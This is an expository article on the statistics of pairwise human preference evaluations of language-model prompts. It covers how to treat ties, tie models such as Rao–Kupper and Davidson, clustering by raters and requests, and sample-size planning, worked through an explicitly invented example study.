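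The later run also suggests that raters often pick an overall winner even when they see advantages on both sides. In about 17% of decisive overall votes, the rater preferred the losing model on at least one of the four qualities. An analyst therefore can't assume that these raters will declare a tie, and should ask raters who do declare one why they did.

Ties on a specific quality can also be quite reliable when raters have something to assess. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), two annotators compared mathematical proofs on five qualities. In the examples the researchers reviewed, both annotators independently recorded a tie when two proofs were similar in some respect. The researchers concluded that ties mostly reflected closeness between the proofs rather than indecision.

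A team can look for both patterns without adding any buttons, by counting ties for each rater and each request. In the invented study, each rater declared an average of five ties in 20 judgments, and each request received an average of three in 12. If every judgment had the same 25% chance of being a tie, we would expect fewer than one of the 60 raters to declare ten or more ties, and only one or two of the 100 requests to receive seven or more. Several raters with ten or more would suggest habit or inattention, while a large group of requests with seven or more would suggest that their outputs really were hard to tell apart.

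Suppose that 20 easy requests produced 200 of the 300 ties, and that the other 40 judgments on those requests split evenly. On the remaining 80 requests, the new prompt would lead by 480 to 380 with 100 ties, a net preference of 10.4 points. The overall figure of 8.3 points would still be right for the full mix of requests, but the team would know that the new prompt made almost no difference on a fifth of them.

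### Should raters have to choose?

A team can avoid interpreting ties by not giving raters a tie option. ASTM's *E2263*, an industry standard for taste tests, allows this kind of forced choice, in which people must pick a sample even if they pick at random. If the choice isn't forced, the test should include a "no preference" option. For language models, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that guidelines for collecting preference data have typically excluded ties.

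Forced choice can reveal a preference that a tie would hide. In a smaller experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, 60 people had to choose a kidney recipient in each of 15 pairs, while another 62 could also leave the choice to a coin flip. The group without the coin option picked the more popular patient in 83% of cases. The group with it picked the more popular patient 581 times, the less popular one 74 times and the coin 275 times. If people had no preference when they chose the coin, splitting those 275 cases evenly between the patients would also give the more popular one about 83%, but it gives only 77%. To reach 83%, about 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patient.

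The groups contained different people, and the significance test treated each person's 15 answers as independent, which overstates the certainty. Flipping a coin is also a fair way to allocate a kidney, so someone might choose it despite having a preference. Raters have no such reason to call two carpet-cleaning answers equal. Even so, hidden preferences could greatly change the result of the invented study. Forced choice would produce a result of 713 to 487 if 71% of the 300 ties leaned towards the new prompt, but 600 each if 200 of them leaned towards the baseline.

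Forced choice can make a trivial difference look decisive. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, whereas most people who could flip a coin did so. Similarly, if two outputs were identical except for a typo, forced choice might give the clean one 95% of the votes. A tie button would show that most raters didn't think the typo worth a preference.

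Choosing when there is no visible difference can also be tiring. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) gave crowdworkers a "not sure" button because earlier work on image compression had found that this option reduced stress and fatigue. The paper cites hearing research in which forcing a choice could make comparisons less efficient.

The effect of a "no preference" option on the statistics is less clear. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated 10,000 experiments in which observers declared no preference whenever a difference fell below a threshold. Counting each tie as half a vote for each condition narrowed the confidence intervals, but it could also bias the results unless the analysis modelled how people use the option. The guide's software couldn't do that, so the guide advised anyone using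 the software to place conditions on a scale not to offer the option.

A tie button doesn't stop people from inventing preferences. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, gave people pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies. Some pairs contained two samples of the same product, and most people reported a preference between them despite having a "no preference" option. Compusense (2018), which makes software for taste tests, found that in every type of test it tried, including some with identical samples, fewer than 30% of people chose "no preference".

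If raters of text behaved this way, the invented study's 25% tie rate could have arisen even if every pair had been identical, so the 900 decisive judgments don't establish that raters saw a difference. The evidence for a difference is their 500 to 400 split, because preferences that raters made up should split evenly once each condition appears equally often on each side. Identical text is easier to recognise than identical orange juice, though, so raters would probably call a tie more often than tasters.

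A team can measure this by mixing in pairs of outputs sampled separately from the baseline prompt. The tie rate on these pairs shows how often raters see no winner when the outputs differ only by chance. If raters tied on half of these pairs but on only a quarter of the pairs comparing the two prompts, the team would have reason to think that raters noticed the change of prompt and disagreed about whether it was an improvement, even if wins and losses were equal.

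Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) examine this kind of comparison for consumer products in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*. They warn that one published test gives too many false positives unless a very large sample has established how people respond to identical products. A small set of same-prompt pairs has the same weakness. With 100 judgments, a tie rate of 25% is uncertain by more than 8 percentage points either way, before allowing for repeated raters and requests.

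Same-prompt pairs may also reveal individual raters' habits. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using identical samples to find and remove people who avoid the "no preference" option. Removing everyone who reported a preference between identical samples would have discarded most of the participants in Kim and colleagues' study.

For most prompt comparisons, it is better to offer a tie button and then ask raters who use it which output they would pick if they had to. This records both that the rater saw no clear winner and any slight preference they had. The team can also ask these raters whether both outputs were good, both were bad, or each was better in some way. Raters may learn to avoid ties because ties take longer. To prevent this, the team can ask a short question after each decisive judgment too, such as whether the difference was large or small.

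## How the treatment of ties changes the result

In the invented study, the new system prompt had 500 wins, 400 losses and 300 ties. The team could report a win rate of 41.7%, 54.2% or 55.6%, depending on how it treats the ties, and the arithmetic would be correct in each case.

### Five ways to count ties

If the team drops the 300 ties, it reports the decisive win rate, *W*/(*W* + *L*) = 500/900, or 55.6%. As a description of the decisive judgments alone, this figure needs no assumption about the ties. But a reader may take it as the share the new prompt would win if every rater had to choose, which is correct only if the new prompt would also have won 55.6% of the ties.

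Splitting the ties gives the half-vote score, (*W* + *T*/2)/*N* = 650/1,200, or 54.2%. Using it to predict how raters would vote if they had to choose assumes that the tied raters would have divided evenly. Using it as a plain score only requires the team to value a tie exactly halfway between a win and a loss, though that isn't always sensible. For example, if the new prompt halves the cost of running the assistant, the team may be as happy with a tie as with a win.

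Net preference, (*W* − *L*)/*N* = 100/1,200, or 8.3 points, is the half-vote score on another scale, so it values ties in the same way. The share of ties links it to the decisive win rate:

net preference = (1 − *T*/*N*) × (2 × decisive win rate − 1).

In the invented study, a quarter of the judgments were ties, so the net preference is 0.75 × 11.1 = 8.3 points. With the same decisive win rate of 55.6%, it would be 11.1 points if there were no ties and 1.1 points if nine in ten judgments were ties.

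A more cautious approach is to give all the ties to one side and then to the other. The new prompt's share then ranges from *W*/*N* to (*W* + *T*)/*N*, or from 41.7% to 66.7%. The range is 25 points wide, the same as the share of ties, because this method makes no assumption about which way the tied raters leaned. It includes 50%, so the new prompt could still lose under forced choice, but only if more than two-thirds of the tied raters leaned towards the baseline. Hidden preferences in the kidney experiment seemed to lean the same way as open ones, so the lower bound may be pessimistic.

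The upper bound is the share of judgments in which raters found the new output at least as good as the baseline's. This figure is useful by itself to a team hoping to save money.

Finally, the team can report all three shares: 41.7% wins, 33.3% losses and 25.0% ties. This requires no assumption, and readers can calculate every other figure from the shares. But they don't give a single number for ranking prompts, so the team still needs a headline figure. For the invented study, that should be the net preference, because the team defined its estimand that way.

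### The significance test hardly changes

The *sign test* uses only the decisive judgments. If raters who name a winner are equally likely to name either condition, *W* − *L* averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(*W* + *L*). The new prompt's lead, measured in standard deviations, is

*z* = (*W* − *L*)/√(*W* + *L*) = 100/√900 = 3.33.

Chance alone would produce a lead this large, in either direction, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 studies. With only two conditions, the Bradley–Terry model gives the same test, as Agresti notes in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (1992).

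To test the net preference instead, the team divides it by its standard error. The average square of the scores +1, 0 and −1 is 900/1,200, or 0.75. Subtracting the square of their mean leaves a variance of 0.743. The standard error is therefore √(0.743/1,200), or 2.49 points, and *z* is 3.35. In terms of counts, the formula is

*z* = (*W* − *L*)/√(*W* + *L* − (*W* − *L*)²/*N*).

Ties affect this result only through *N* in the last term. That term is 8.3 here, while *W* + *L* is 900. The half-vote score gives exactly the same *z*, so the choice between these treatments changes the size and meaning of the reported effect but hardly affects the evidence that one exists. Both *z* values are too high because the calculations assume independent judgments, although the same raters and requests appear in multiple judgments.

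Entering the half-vote score into a standard formula for proportions makes *z* too small. Treating 650 out of 1,200 as ordinary wins gives a *z* of only 2.89. The formula assumes that every judgment scores either 0 or 1, so it overestimates the random variation when some judgments are ties, which always score a half. Tossing a coin to pick a winner for each tie would actually add that variation and weaken the test for no benefit.

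### Rao and Kupper: ties as differences too small to notice

In the Bradley–Terry model, the new condition wins with probability *r*/(*r* + 1), where *r* is its strength divided by the baseline's. With 500 wins and 400 losses, *r* is 1.25. The model assigns no probability to ties, so modelling them requires an added assumption about where they come from.

One way to picture the model is to suppose that a rater perceives some difference in quality between the two outputs. This perceived difference varies from judgment to judgment along a bell-shaped curve centred on log *r*, and the rater picks the new output whenever the difference is above zero. In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added a threshold. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* explains, they reasoned that some judges can't detect small differences, and that a judge declares a tie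 when the perceived difference falls below the threshold. If *θ* is the exponential of that threshold, the probabilities are

- new condition wins: *r*/(*r* + *θ*)
- baseline wins: 1/(1 + *θr*)
- tie: whatever remains.

When *θ* is 1, the threshold is zero and the model is Bradley–Terry again.

The model can be fitted to the invented study by hand. The new condition won 5/12 of the judgments, which requires *θ*/*r* = 1.4. The baseline won 1/3, which requires *θr* = 2. Multiplying the two equations gives *θ*² = 2.8, so *θ* is 1.673. Dividing the second by the first gives *r*² = 1.429, so *r* is 1.195. On the logarithmic scale, the threshold is 0.515 and the typical difference between the outputs is 0.178. Under this model, a difference has to be almost three times the typical one before a rater names a winner.

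### Davidson: ties that leave the odds alone

R. R. Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a principle called Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Adding a tie button should therefore leave the ratio of wins to losses equal to *r*. Davidson also wanted ties to be most common between equals, so he made their probability proportional to the geometric mean of the win and loss probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The three outcomes then have these relative weights:

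- new condition wins: *r*
- baseline wins: 1
- tie: *ν*√*r*.

Dividing each weight by the sum of all three turns it into a probability. The parameter *ν* sets how common ties are.

For a single pair of conditions, Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives the solution directly as *r* = *W*/*L* and *ν* = *T*/√(*WL*). In the invented study, *r* is 500/400, or 1.25, and *ν* is 300/√200,000, or 0.671. The tie parameter is easier to understand as a tie rate. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, show that two equally strong items tie with probability *ν*/(2 + *ν*), which is 25.1% here. The corresponding figure for the Rao–Kupper model, (*θ* − 1)/(*θ* + 1), is 25.2%. Published values of *ν* are directly comparable only if they come from the same formula. Some papers, including *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate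 Ties*, put a 2 in front of *ν*, which would give 0.335 for the same data.

### Why the two strength ratios differ

Davidson's ratio equals the decisive odds because ties take votes from both sides in proportion. The model is equivalent to one in which the rater first decides whether to name a winner, then chooses which one exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a two-stage structure of this kind to model whether an AI judge comparing two texts mentions a feature and, if so, which text wins on that feature.

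In the Rao–Kupper model, a judgment is a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. These small differences favour the two sides almost equally, so removing the ties leaves judgments that are split more unevenly, and the decisive odds of 1.25 exaggerate the underlying ratio of 1.195. The gap grows with the threshold. If almost every judgment is a tie, the Rao–Kupper ratio is close to the square root of the decisive odds.

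The models therefore predict different results if the tie button were removed. With no threshold, the Rao–Kupper model predicts that the new prompt would win 54.4% of all judgments, including about 153 of the 300 ties. Under Luce's axiom, Davidson's model predicts 55.6%, including about 167 of the ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives the new prompt 150 of them. Asking the tied raters to choose would barely separate these forecasts, because a count from 300 answers has a standard deviation of about 9 from chance alone.

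Some statisticians dislike the way ties drop out of Davidson's ratio. Edwards, who writes about chess, cites an objection by H. A. David and illustrates it with two players who score 48 and 24 points, with a draw worth half a point to each. The strength ratio is 2 if they had no draws, but 4 if they had 32, because the stronger player then won 32 games and lost 8. Edwards thinks that many draws should make two players look closer, and proposes estimating strengths from points first, then estimating how often players draw. For the invented study, this method gives a ratio of 650/550, or 1.18.

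The two ratios differ largely because they are based on different meanings of "strength". The ratio of 1.25 compares how often raters name each prompt as the winner, while the ratio of 1.18 compares the points each prompt collects. A team that reports either one should say which it is.

### The model behind half a vote

Counting a tie as half a win in rating software implies a particular model of ties. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, derived this model for Elo, the rating system used in chess. If *p* is a player's expected score, the implied probabilities are *p*² for a win, (1 − *p*)² for a loss and 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a draw. Edwards points out that this is Davidson's model with *ν* fixed at 2. In this model, each game consists of two hidden contests, and the game is a draw when each player wins one.

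Equally matched players would then draw half their games. With the invented study's half-vote score of 54.2%, the hidden model predicts about 352 wins, 252 losses and 596 ties, almost twice the actual number of ties. The team therefore shouldn't use a rating fitted this way to predict how often users will prefer the new prompt outright, although 54.2% can still be correct as an average score.

### When two conditions need no model

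The shares of wins, losses and ties must add up to 100%, so only two of them can vary freely. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models each have two parameters, and both reproduce the invented study's 500 wins, 400 losses and 300 ties exactly. Agresti's formula gives zero degrees of freedom for checking either model, so their perfect fit is not evidence for either one. The team can simply report the shares, the net preference and a test.

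A model is useful when the team compares several prompts, because each pair then carries some information about the others. It also lets the team adjust for screen position or other features of a comparison. With several prompts, however, the model's errors can be large enough to matter. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both models to Chatbot Arena votes, with one tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, and found errors of more than 10% for ties. Letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair reduced the errors by a factor of about 100.

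One possible reason is that ties depend on quality as well as closeness. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, argues that researchers rarely adopt the usual tie models because those models fit real data poorly, and proposes one in which strong chess players can draw more often than weak ones. Similarly, two excellent answers to the carpet question might tie more often than two mediocre ones, even if the gap in quality were the same.

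How ties are treated may make little difference to a ranking. In a balanced comparison, where every pair of prompts receives the same number of judgments, Davidson's model always ranks the prompts in the same order as counting each tie as half a win for both, as Firth and colleagues explain. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't guarantee this. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, call half-win counting a heuristic and consider explicit models of ties more natural for ranking language models, but in a balanced comparison it would give the same order as Davidson's model.

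The treatment of ties sometimes makes little difference. In an example from *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), students in Vienna compared six European universities in pairs and expressed no preference in about 11% of their answers. Splitting those answers evenly put London 0.982 units ahead of Stockholm, the least popular choice, while a threshold model like Rao and Kupper's, but with a normal curve, put London 0.998 units ahead. Both methods ranked all six universities in the same order.

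### Five-point scales

Agresti describes two models for graded scales like the one Cohere's raters used. Both keep the grades in order instead of merging them into wins and losses. The *cumulative* model adds another threshold to the Rao–Kupper model. A rater says "slightly better" when the perceived difference passes only the lower threshold, and "much better" when it also passes the higher one. The *adjacent-categories* model extends Davidson's model. If the odds of a slight win against a slight loss are *λ*, the odds of a strong win against a strong loss must be *λ*².

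Agresti fitted both models to an older experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale, and both fitted well. Under the adjacent-categories model, the estimated odds favouring the best ribbon over the worst were 3.4 for a mild preference, 11.5 for a moderate one and 38.9 for a strong one. That pattern is plausible when one product is better all round, but it may not hold for a new system prompt that improves most answers slightly and makes a few much worse.

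Suppose that raters in the invented study had also graded their preferences, as follows.

| Grade (invented study) | New condition better | Baseline better |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 100 | 150 |
| Slightly better | 400 | 250 |
| Total | 500 | 400 |

The 300 ties are unchanged. The odds for slight preferences are 400/250, or 1.6, so the adjacent-categories model implies odds of about 2.6 for strong ones, but the actual odds are 0.67. Fitting the model to all five grades gives odds of 1.06 for slight preferences and 1.13 for strong ones, which match neither observed value and make the two prompts look almost equal. The cumulative model also fails because it assumes the same odds ratio at both thresholds, whereas the observed ratios are 1.43 for winning by any margin and 0.64 for winning by a large one.

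With five grades and two conditions, Agresti's formula leaves one degree of freedom, which is enough to test the model's fit. The standard measure of misfit for the adjacent-categories model is about 43. If the model were right, this measure would exceed 3.8 only one time in 20. When the model fits this badly, the team should report the share of judgments in each of the five grades. The new prompt received 150 more slight preferences than the other prompt but 50 fewer strong ones, so its lead disappears if a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one.

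When the pattern is more regular, an ordered model can detect a difference with fewer judgments than a count of wins and losses, and Agresti expects the gain to be considerable for many common distributions. But people use scales differently. Cattelan describes research in which some people may have used only part of the scale, and also describes models that give different groups their own thresholds. With two prompts, it is simpler to publish the grades and merge them into wins, losses and ties than to fit such a model.

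### The case for and against dropping ties

The main summaries of the invented study are fairly close together because only 25% of the judgments are ties. In a second invented result, raters give 1,000 judgments on another prompt change, with 50 wins, 30 losses and 920 ties.

| Quantity | First invented result | Second invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties | 500, 400, 300 | 50, 30, 920 |
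| Decisive win rate | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| Half-vote score | 54.2% | 51.0% |
| Net preference | 8.3 points | 2.0 points |
| All ties to one side | 41.7% to 66.7% | 5.0% to 97.0% |
| Sign test | *z* = 3.33 | *z* = 2.24 |
| Net preference test | *z* = 3.35 | *z* = 2.24 |
| Davidson strength ratio | 1.250 | 1.667 |
| Rao–Kupper strength ratio | 1.195 | 1.305 |

The second change has a higher decisive win rate than the first, but less than a quarter of the first's net preference. Both models also give the second change a higher strength ratio, because they account for its many ties with a high tendency to tie. Neither model shows whether the raters missed real differences or the outputs were nearly identical.

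Dropping ties is reasonable when the question is which output people choose when they see a difference. The 920 ties favour neither side, so they give no evidence about which side raters prefer. The number of ties may also depend on incidental features of the study. If the team had added 1,000 requests as easy as naming the capital of Australia, and raters had tied on all of them, the second result's net preference would have fallen from 2.0 points to 1.0, while the decisive win rate would have stayed at 62.5%. The decisive win rate can therefore be easier to compare between studies that differ in how many easy requests they include or how strongly they discourage ties.

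The 62.5% figure becomes misleading when the team presents it as the effect of switching prompts. A statistics course page from the University of Minnesota illustrates the problem by adding a million ties to a small data set. The sign test discards them all, so the *p*-value stays at 0.00046 even though the treatment now makes no difference in almost every case. According to the page, the test is valid for comparing the chances of a win and a loss, but researchers usually want to know something else. Rao and Kupper similarly objected that models without ties were "not making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class".

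Dey, Manjourides and Randles also think that deleting ties doesn't suit the aims of most applications, and recommend testing the median instead. The median works poorly when there are only three possible answers. In the second invented result the median judgment is a tie, which seems fair. But it is also a tie in the first, because neither wins nor losses make up half of the 1,200 judgments, so a test of the median would not detect the new prompt's lead of 100 judgments. Net preference keeps the ties and still shows that lead.

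Dropping ties also changes how much each request counts. In the earlier example, 20 easy requests produced 200 of the invented study's 300 ties. Those requests accounted for 20% of all judgments but only 40 of the 900 decisive ones, or 4.4%, so the decisive win rate gives them less than a quarter of their proper weight. Raters who seldom declare ties gain influence in the same way. If the estimand covers everything users ask, the team would have to reweight the decisive judgments or keep the ties.

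The half-vote score can also mislead when ties are this common. Entering 510 "wins" out of 1,000 into the standard formula for proportions gives a *z* of 0.63 instead of 2.24, so a careless analyst could conclude that there was no evidence of a difference. The score is also a fragile forecast of what would happen if raters had to choose, because the baseline would come out ahead if just over 51% of the raters who chose a tie leaned towards it.

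For the second result, the team could write that the new prompt won 5% of judgments, lost 3% and tied 92%, for a net preference of 2.0 points, and that it won 62.5% of the 80 decisive judgments. A reader can then see that switching would give a small benefit if it had no drawbacks, but would be hard to justify if the new prompt made the assistant noticeably slower.

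## How certain the result is when raters and requests repeat

The *z* of 3.35 for the invented study's net preference is too high because it is calculated as if the 1,200 judgments were independent, but they come from only 60 raters and 100 requests. A rater who likes short answers will tend to favour whichever prompt produces them, in all 20 of their judgments. If most of the 12 people who judge a request reject the same bad answer, the twelfth person's choice adds little information beyond the first few. Statisticians call this similarity between judgments *clustering*.

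### What a repeated judgment is worth

Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the correlation between two judgments by the same rater, and *r*<sub>2</sub> the correlation between two judgments on the same request. A correlation of 0 means that the two are no more alike than any other two judgments, and 1 means that they always match. Each judgment in the invented study shares its rater with 19 others and its request with 11 others. The *design effect*, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate, is therefore approximately

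1 + (20 − 1)*r*<sub>1</sub> + (12 − 1)*r*<sub>2</sub>.

If we assume correlations of 0.05 within raters and 0.10 within requests, repetition multiplies the variance by 1 + 0.95 + 1.10, or 3.05. The 1,200 judgments give about as much information as 393 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3.05, rising from 2.49 to 4.35 points, and *z* falls from 3.35 to 1.92. The 95% interval for net preference now includes zero, running from about −0.2 to 17 points.

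Published measurements of agreement vary a lot. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, and the correlation within a pair was only 0.03 for their overall preference. Feng and colleagues report agreement between physicians of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of their five questions, using a chance-corrected measure that behaves much like *r*<sub>2</sub>. The invented study's *z* would be 2.22 if the within-request correlation were 0.03, and 1.46 if it were 0.30. Whether the lead counts as significant therefore depends on the assumed value, so the team should estimate both correlations from its own data.

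### Allowing for raters and requests

The simplest remedy is to average by request. The team calculates the net preference among the 12 judgments on each request and treats the 100 averages as its data. Their mean is still 8.3 points, because every request has the same number of judgments. The standard error is the standard deviation of the averages divided by √100. This method accounts for the similarity between judgments on the same request without having to guess *r*<sub>2</sub>, but it ignores the similarity between judgments by the same rater. Averaging by rater would account for that but ignore the similarity within requests.

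To allow for both, the team can add the variance from averaging by request to the variance from averaging by rater, then subtract the variance that treats all judgments as independent. Without the subtraction, the random variation of individual judgments would count twice, because both variances include it. In squared points, the result is 13.0 + 12.1 − 6.2 = 18.9, and the square root is 4.35 again. The table shows the expected values under the assumed correlations.

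| What the calculation lets vary (invented study) | Claim it supports | Design effect | *z* | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments only | None that the team wants, because raters and requests repeat | 1.00 | 3.35 | 3.5 to 13.2 |
| Requests | These 60 raters, judging new requests | 2.10 | 2.31 | 1.3 to 15.4 |
| Raters | New raters, judging these 100 pairs of outputs | 1.95 | 2.40 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
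| Requests and raters | New raters, judging new requests | 3.05 | 1.92 | −0.2 to 16.9 |

The team needs the last row because its estimand covers users and requests in general. Since each request has its own saved pair of outputs, letting requests vary also accounts for chance variation in the model's outputs.

Feng and colleagues computed separate intervals by resampling questions and physicians. Combining these intervals gives a rough check of whether OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy holds for new physicians and new questions together. Adding the two variances in full, which overstates the uncertainty, gives an interval of about 16 to 33 points, so the lead holds.

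Resampling can also let both factors vary at once. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes the method, which works as follows for the invented study:

1. Draw 100 requests at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 raters from the original 60 in the same way.
3. Keep the judgments where a drawn rater meets a drawn request. If a rater came up twice and the carpet question three times, that rater's judgment on it counts six times.
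4. Calculate the net preference, repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

In a similar example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), one participant's five answers on one item become 30 after the same draws. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites McCullagh's proof that no resampling method is exact for data in which raters and items cross. Resampling each factor independently tends to overstate the variance, though usually only mildly.

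The excess is small when each rater and each request has hundreds of judgments. In the invented study, each rater has 20 and each request has 12, so the method would give a design effect of about 5 instead of 3.05 and an interval from −2.6 to 19.3 points. The excess arises because the method weights each judgment by the product of two random counts, which roughly triples the contribution of one-off variation. The add-and-subtract calculation is more accurate here.

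### Mixed-effects regression

A mixed-effects regression estimates how much raters and requests differ, and uses those estimates to set the width of the interval. For net preference, the model is

score = average + rater's shift + request's shift + remainder,

where the score is +1, 0 or −1. The shifts are *random effects*, which means that the model treats these raters and requests as samples from larger populations and usually assumes that their shifts follow bell-shaped curves. If the samples are representative, the result supports a claim about new raters and new requests.

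The logistic version models the log odds of a win and has to leave out ties. *PLURAL* (2026), a study of adapting language models to different cultures, used it for blind comparisons by people in India, Brazil and Japan, with random effects for participant, question and country. Three countries are too few to show how much countries in general differ. The estimated probability that people preferred the adapted model to the unadapted one was 0.66, with a *z* of 4.26. A logistic estimate describes a typical rater on a typical question, so it can lie slightly further from 50% than the population average.

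The study of short stories shows how much the choice of method can matter. For each pair of stories, its seven students answered six questions by choosing between a story from a model trained to reason at length and one from a model without that training. The six questions and three pairings of models gave 18 results, each based on 140 judgments. When the researchers resampled only the story pairs, 10 of the 18 intervals excluded 50%. When they resampled the students, five did. A mixed-effects regression with random effects for students and story pairs also gave five.

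For example, the students preferred GPT-5's story to GPT-4o's in 60.0% of judgments when GPT-5 chose its own reasoning length. Treating the 140 judgments as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 68%, but the regression gives 43.4% to 77.5%. Across all the pairings, one student preferred the reasoning model in 80% of pairs and another in 37%. Having the same students judge more stories can't show whether other readers would resemble the first or the second. Seven students are also too few to measure accurately how much readers differ, so even the wide interval is uncertain.

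### How many judgments to collect

A team can calculate in advance how many judgments it needs to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. Let *d* be the decisive win rate minus one half. If *n* decisive judgments are independent and the two conditions are close, the win rate has a standard error of about 1/(2√*n*). The result is significant at the usual 5% level if the observed gap from 50% exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap will vary around the true one, so for 90% of studies to pass that mark, the true gap must be another 1.28 standard errors larger. Therefore

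*d* = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√*n*), which rearranges to *n* = 2.63/*d*².

Lee gives the same formula. Halving the gap quadruples the number of judgments needed. In the invented data, *d* is 0.0556 and *n* is 851 decisive judgments. Since a quarter of judgments are ties, the team would need about 1,135 in total, so its 1,200 look sufficient.

A sample of 1,135 judgments is too small when raters and requests repeat. Multiplying 1,135 by the design effect of 3.05 gives about 3,460 judgments, which would take 173 raters and 288 requests if each rater still gives 20 judgments and each request still receives 12. If the true net preference is 8.3 points, a study of the original size would find a significant result just under half the time.

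Lee suggests estimating *d* from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 with a win rate of 56% implies that the full study needs about 731 decisive judgments. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, fewer than 70 judgments would be enough, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to detect. A safer approach is to calculate *n* from the smallest difference that would change the team's decision.

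Close comparisons are fairly common in Lee's data, where six of the 34 model pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. A margin of exactly 0.10 needs 263 judgments, but the median among these six was 0.072, which needs 506. With only 34 pairs, the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 34%. Lee also notes that lopsided pairs tend to attract more votes, which makes them more likely to reach the 200 decisive votes the analysis required. Two versions of a system prompt on one model will probably be closer than a typical pair of models, so teams comparing prompts will probably need large samples more often than these figures suggest.

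Lee found that clustering made almost no difference, but more than 99.9% of the prompts in those comparisons appeared only once for a given pair of models, so Lee couldn't have detected much clustering by request. Lee also didn't test for clustering by rater. The finding therefore doesn't apply to a study in which 12 people read each pair of outputs. Rater behaviour mattered in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), where keeping track of the same raters across items increased the budget needed for a significant result.

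Lee's separate calculation for correlated judgments overstates the sample size most studies need, because it treats all judgments as a single cluster. Under that assumption, if the win rate is 55% and the correlation is only 0.001, no sample size gives 90% power. In the invented study's layout, correlations of 0.001 within raters and requests would raise the required sample size by only 3%.

### Do half-votes need a larger sample?

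Lee argues that including ties makes differences harder to detect. The 10th-percentile margin between model pairs was 0.133 with ties dropped and 0.105 with ties counted as half-votes, and the reported number of judgments needed rose from 186 to 300. Counting every tie against one model raised it to 385. These counts are about a quarter higher than 2.63/*d*² gives for the same margins, but comparing them with each other is a larger problem.

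The half-vote score is closer to 50% than the decisive win rate, but it also varies less. If *t* is the share of ties, splitting them multiplies the margin by 1 − *t*. In the invented study, the margin falls from 5.56 to 4.17 points. When the two conditions are close, ties also reduce the variance of a judgment's score from 0.25, the value for a coin flip, to about (1 − *t*)/4, or 0.1875. The required number of judgments, including ties, is

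*n* = 2.63(1 − *t*) / [(1 − *t*)*d*]² = 2.63 / [(1 − *t*)*d*²].

This is 1,135 for the invented study, the same total as when the team drops the ties. The binomial formula ignores this reduction, so using it with the 4.17-point margin gives about 1,513, which is a third too many.

Lee's figure therefore rises from 186 to 300 partly because dropping ties counts only decisive judgments, whereas splitting them counts every judgment, and partly because the half-vote calculation uses too large a variance. As Lee says, a tie carries no information about which model raters prefer, so a study with many ties needs more judgments in total, whether the analyst splits the ties or drops them.

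### More raters or more requests?

With *I* raters, *J* requests and *N* judgments spread evenly, the variance of the net preference is proportional to

*r*<sub>1</sub>/*I* + *r*<sub>2</sub>/*J* + (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)/*N*.

More judgments from the same people on the same requests reduce only the last term. The table applies the formula to the invented study, keeping the 8.3-point lead and the assumed correlations.

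| Layout (invented study) | Judgments | Standard error, in points | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 raters, 100 requests | 1,200 | 4.35 | 1.92 |
| 60 raters, 100 requests, everyone judges everything | 6,000 | 3.83 | 2.18 |
| 120 raters, 100 requests | 1,200 | 3.97 | 2.10 |
| 60 raters, 200 requests | 1,200 | 3.90 | 2.14 |
| 120 raters, 200 requests | 1,200 | 3.47 | 2.40 |

Doubling the requests from 100 to 200, with six judgments on each instead of 12, reduces uncertainty almost as much as collecting five times as many judgments on the original 100. Generating outputs for another 100 requests usually costs far less than collecting 4,800 more human judgments.

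The advantage of new requests grows with agreement between raters. If everyone agrees about the carpet answers, a second rater adds no information, but if people barely agree, as in the study of short stories, another rater on the same request adds almost as much information as a rater on a new one. Feng and colleagues' physicians agreed more than those students did, but each question had only about two ratings, so the repetition made the study's result only slightly less certain.

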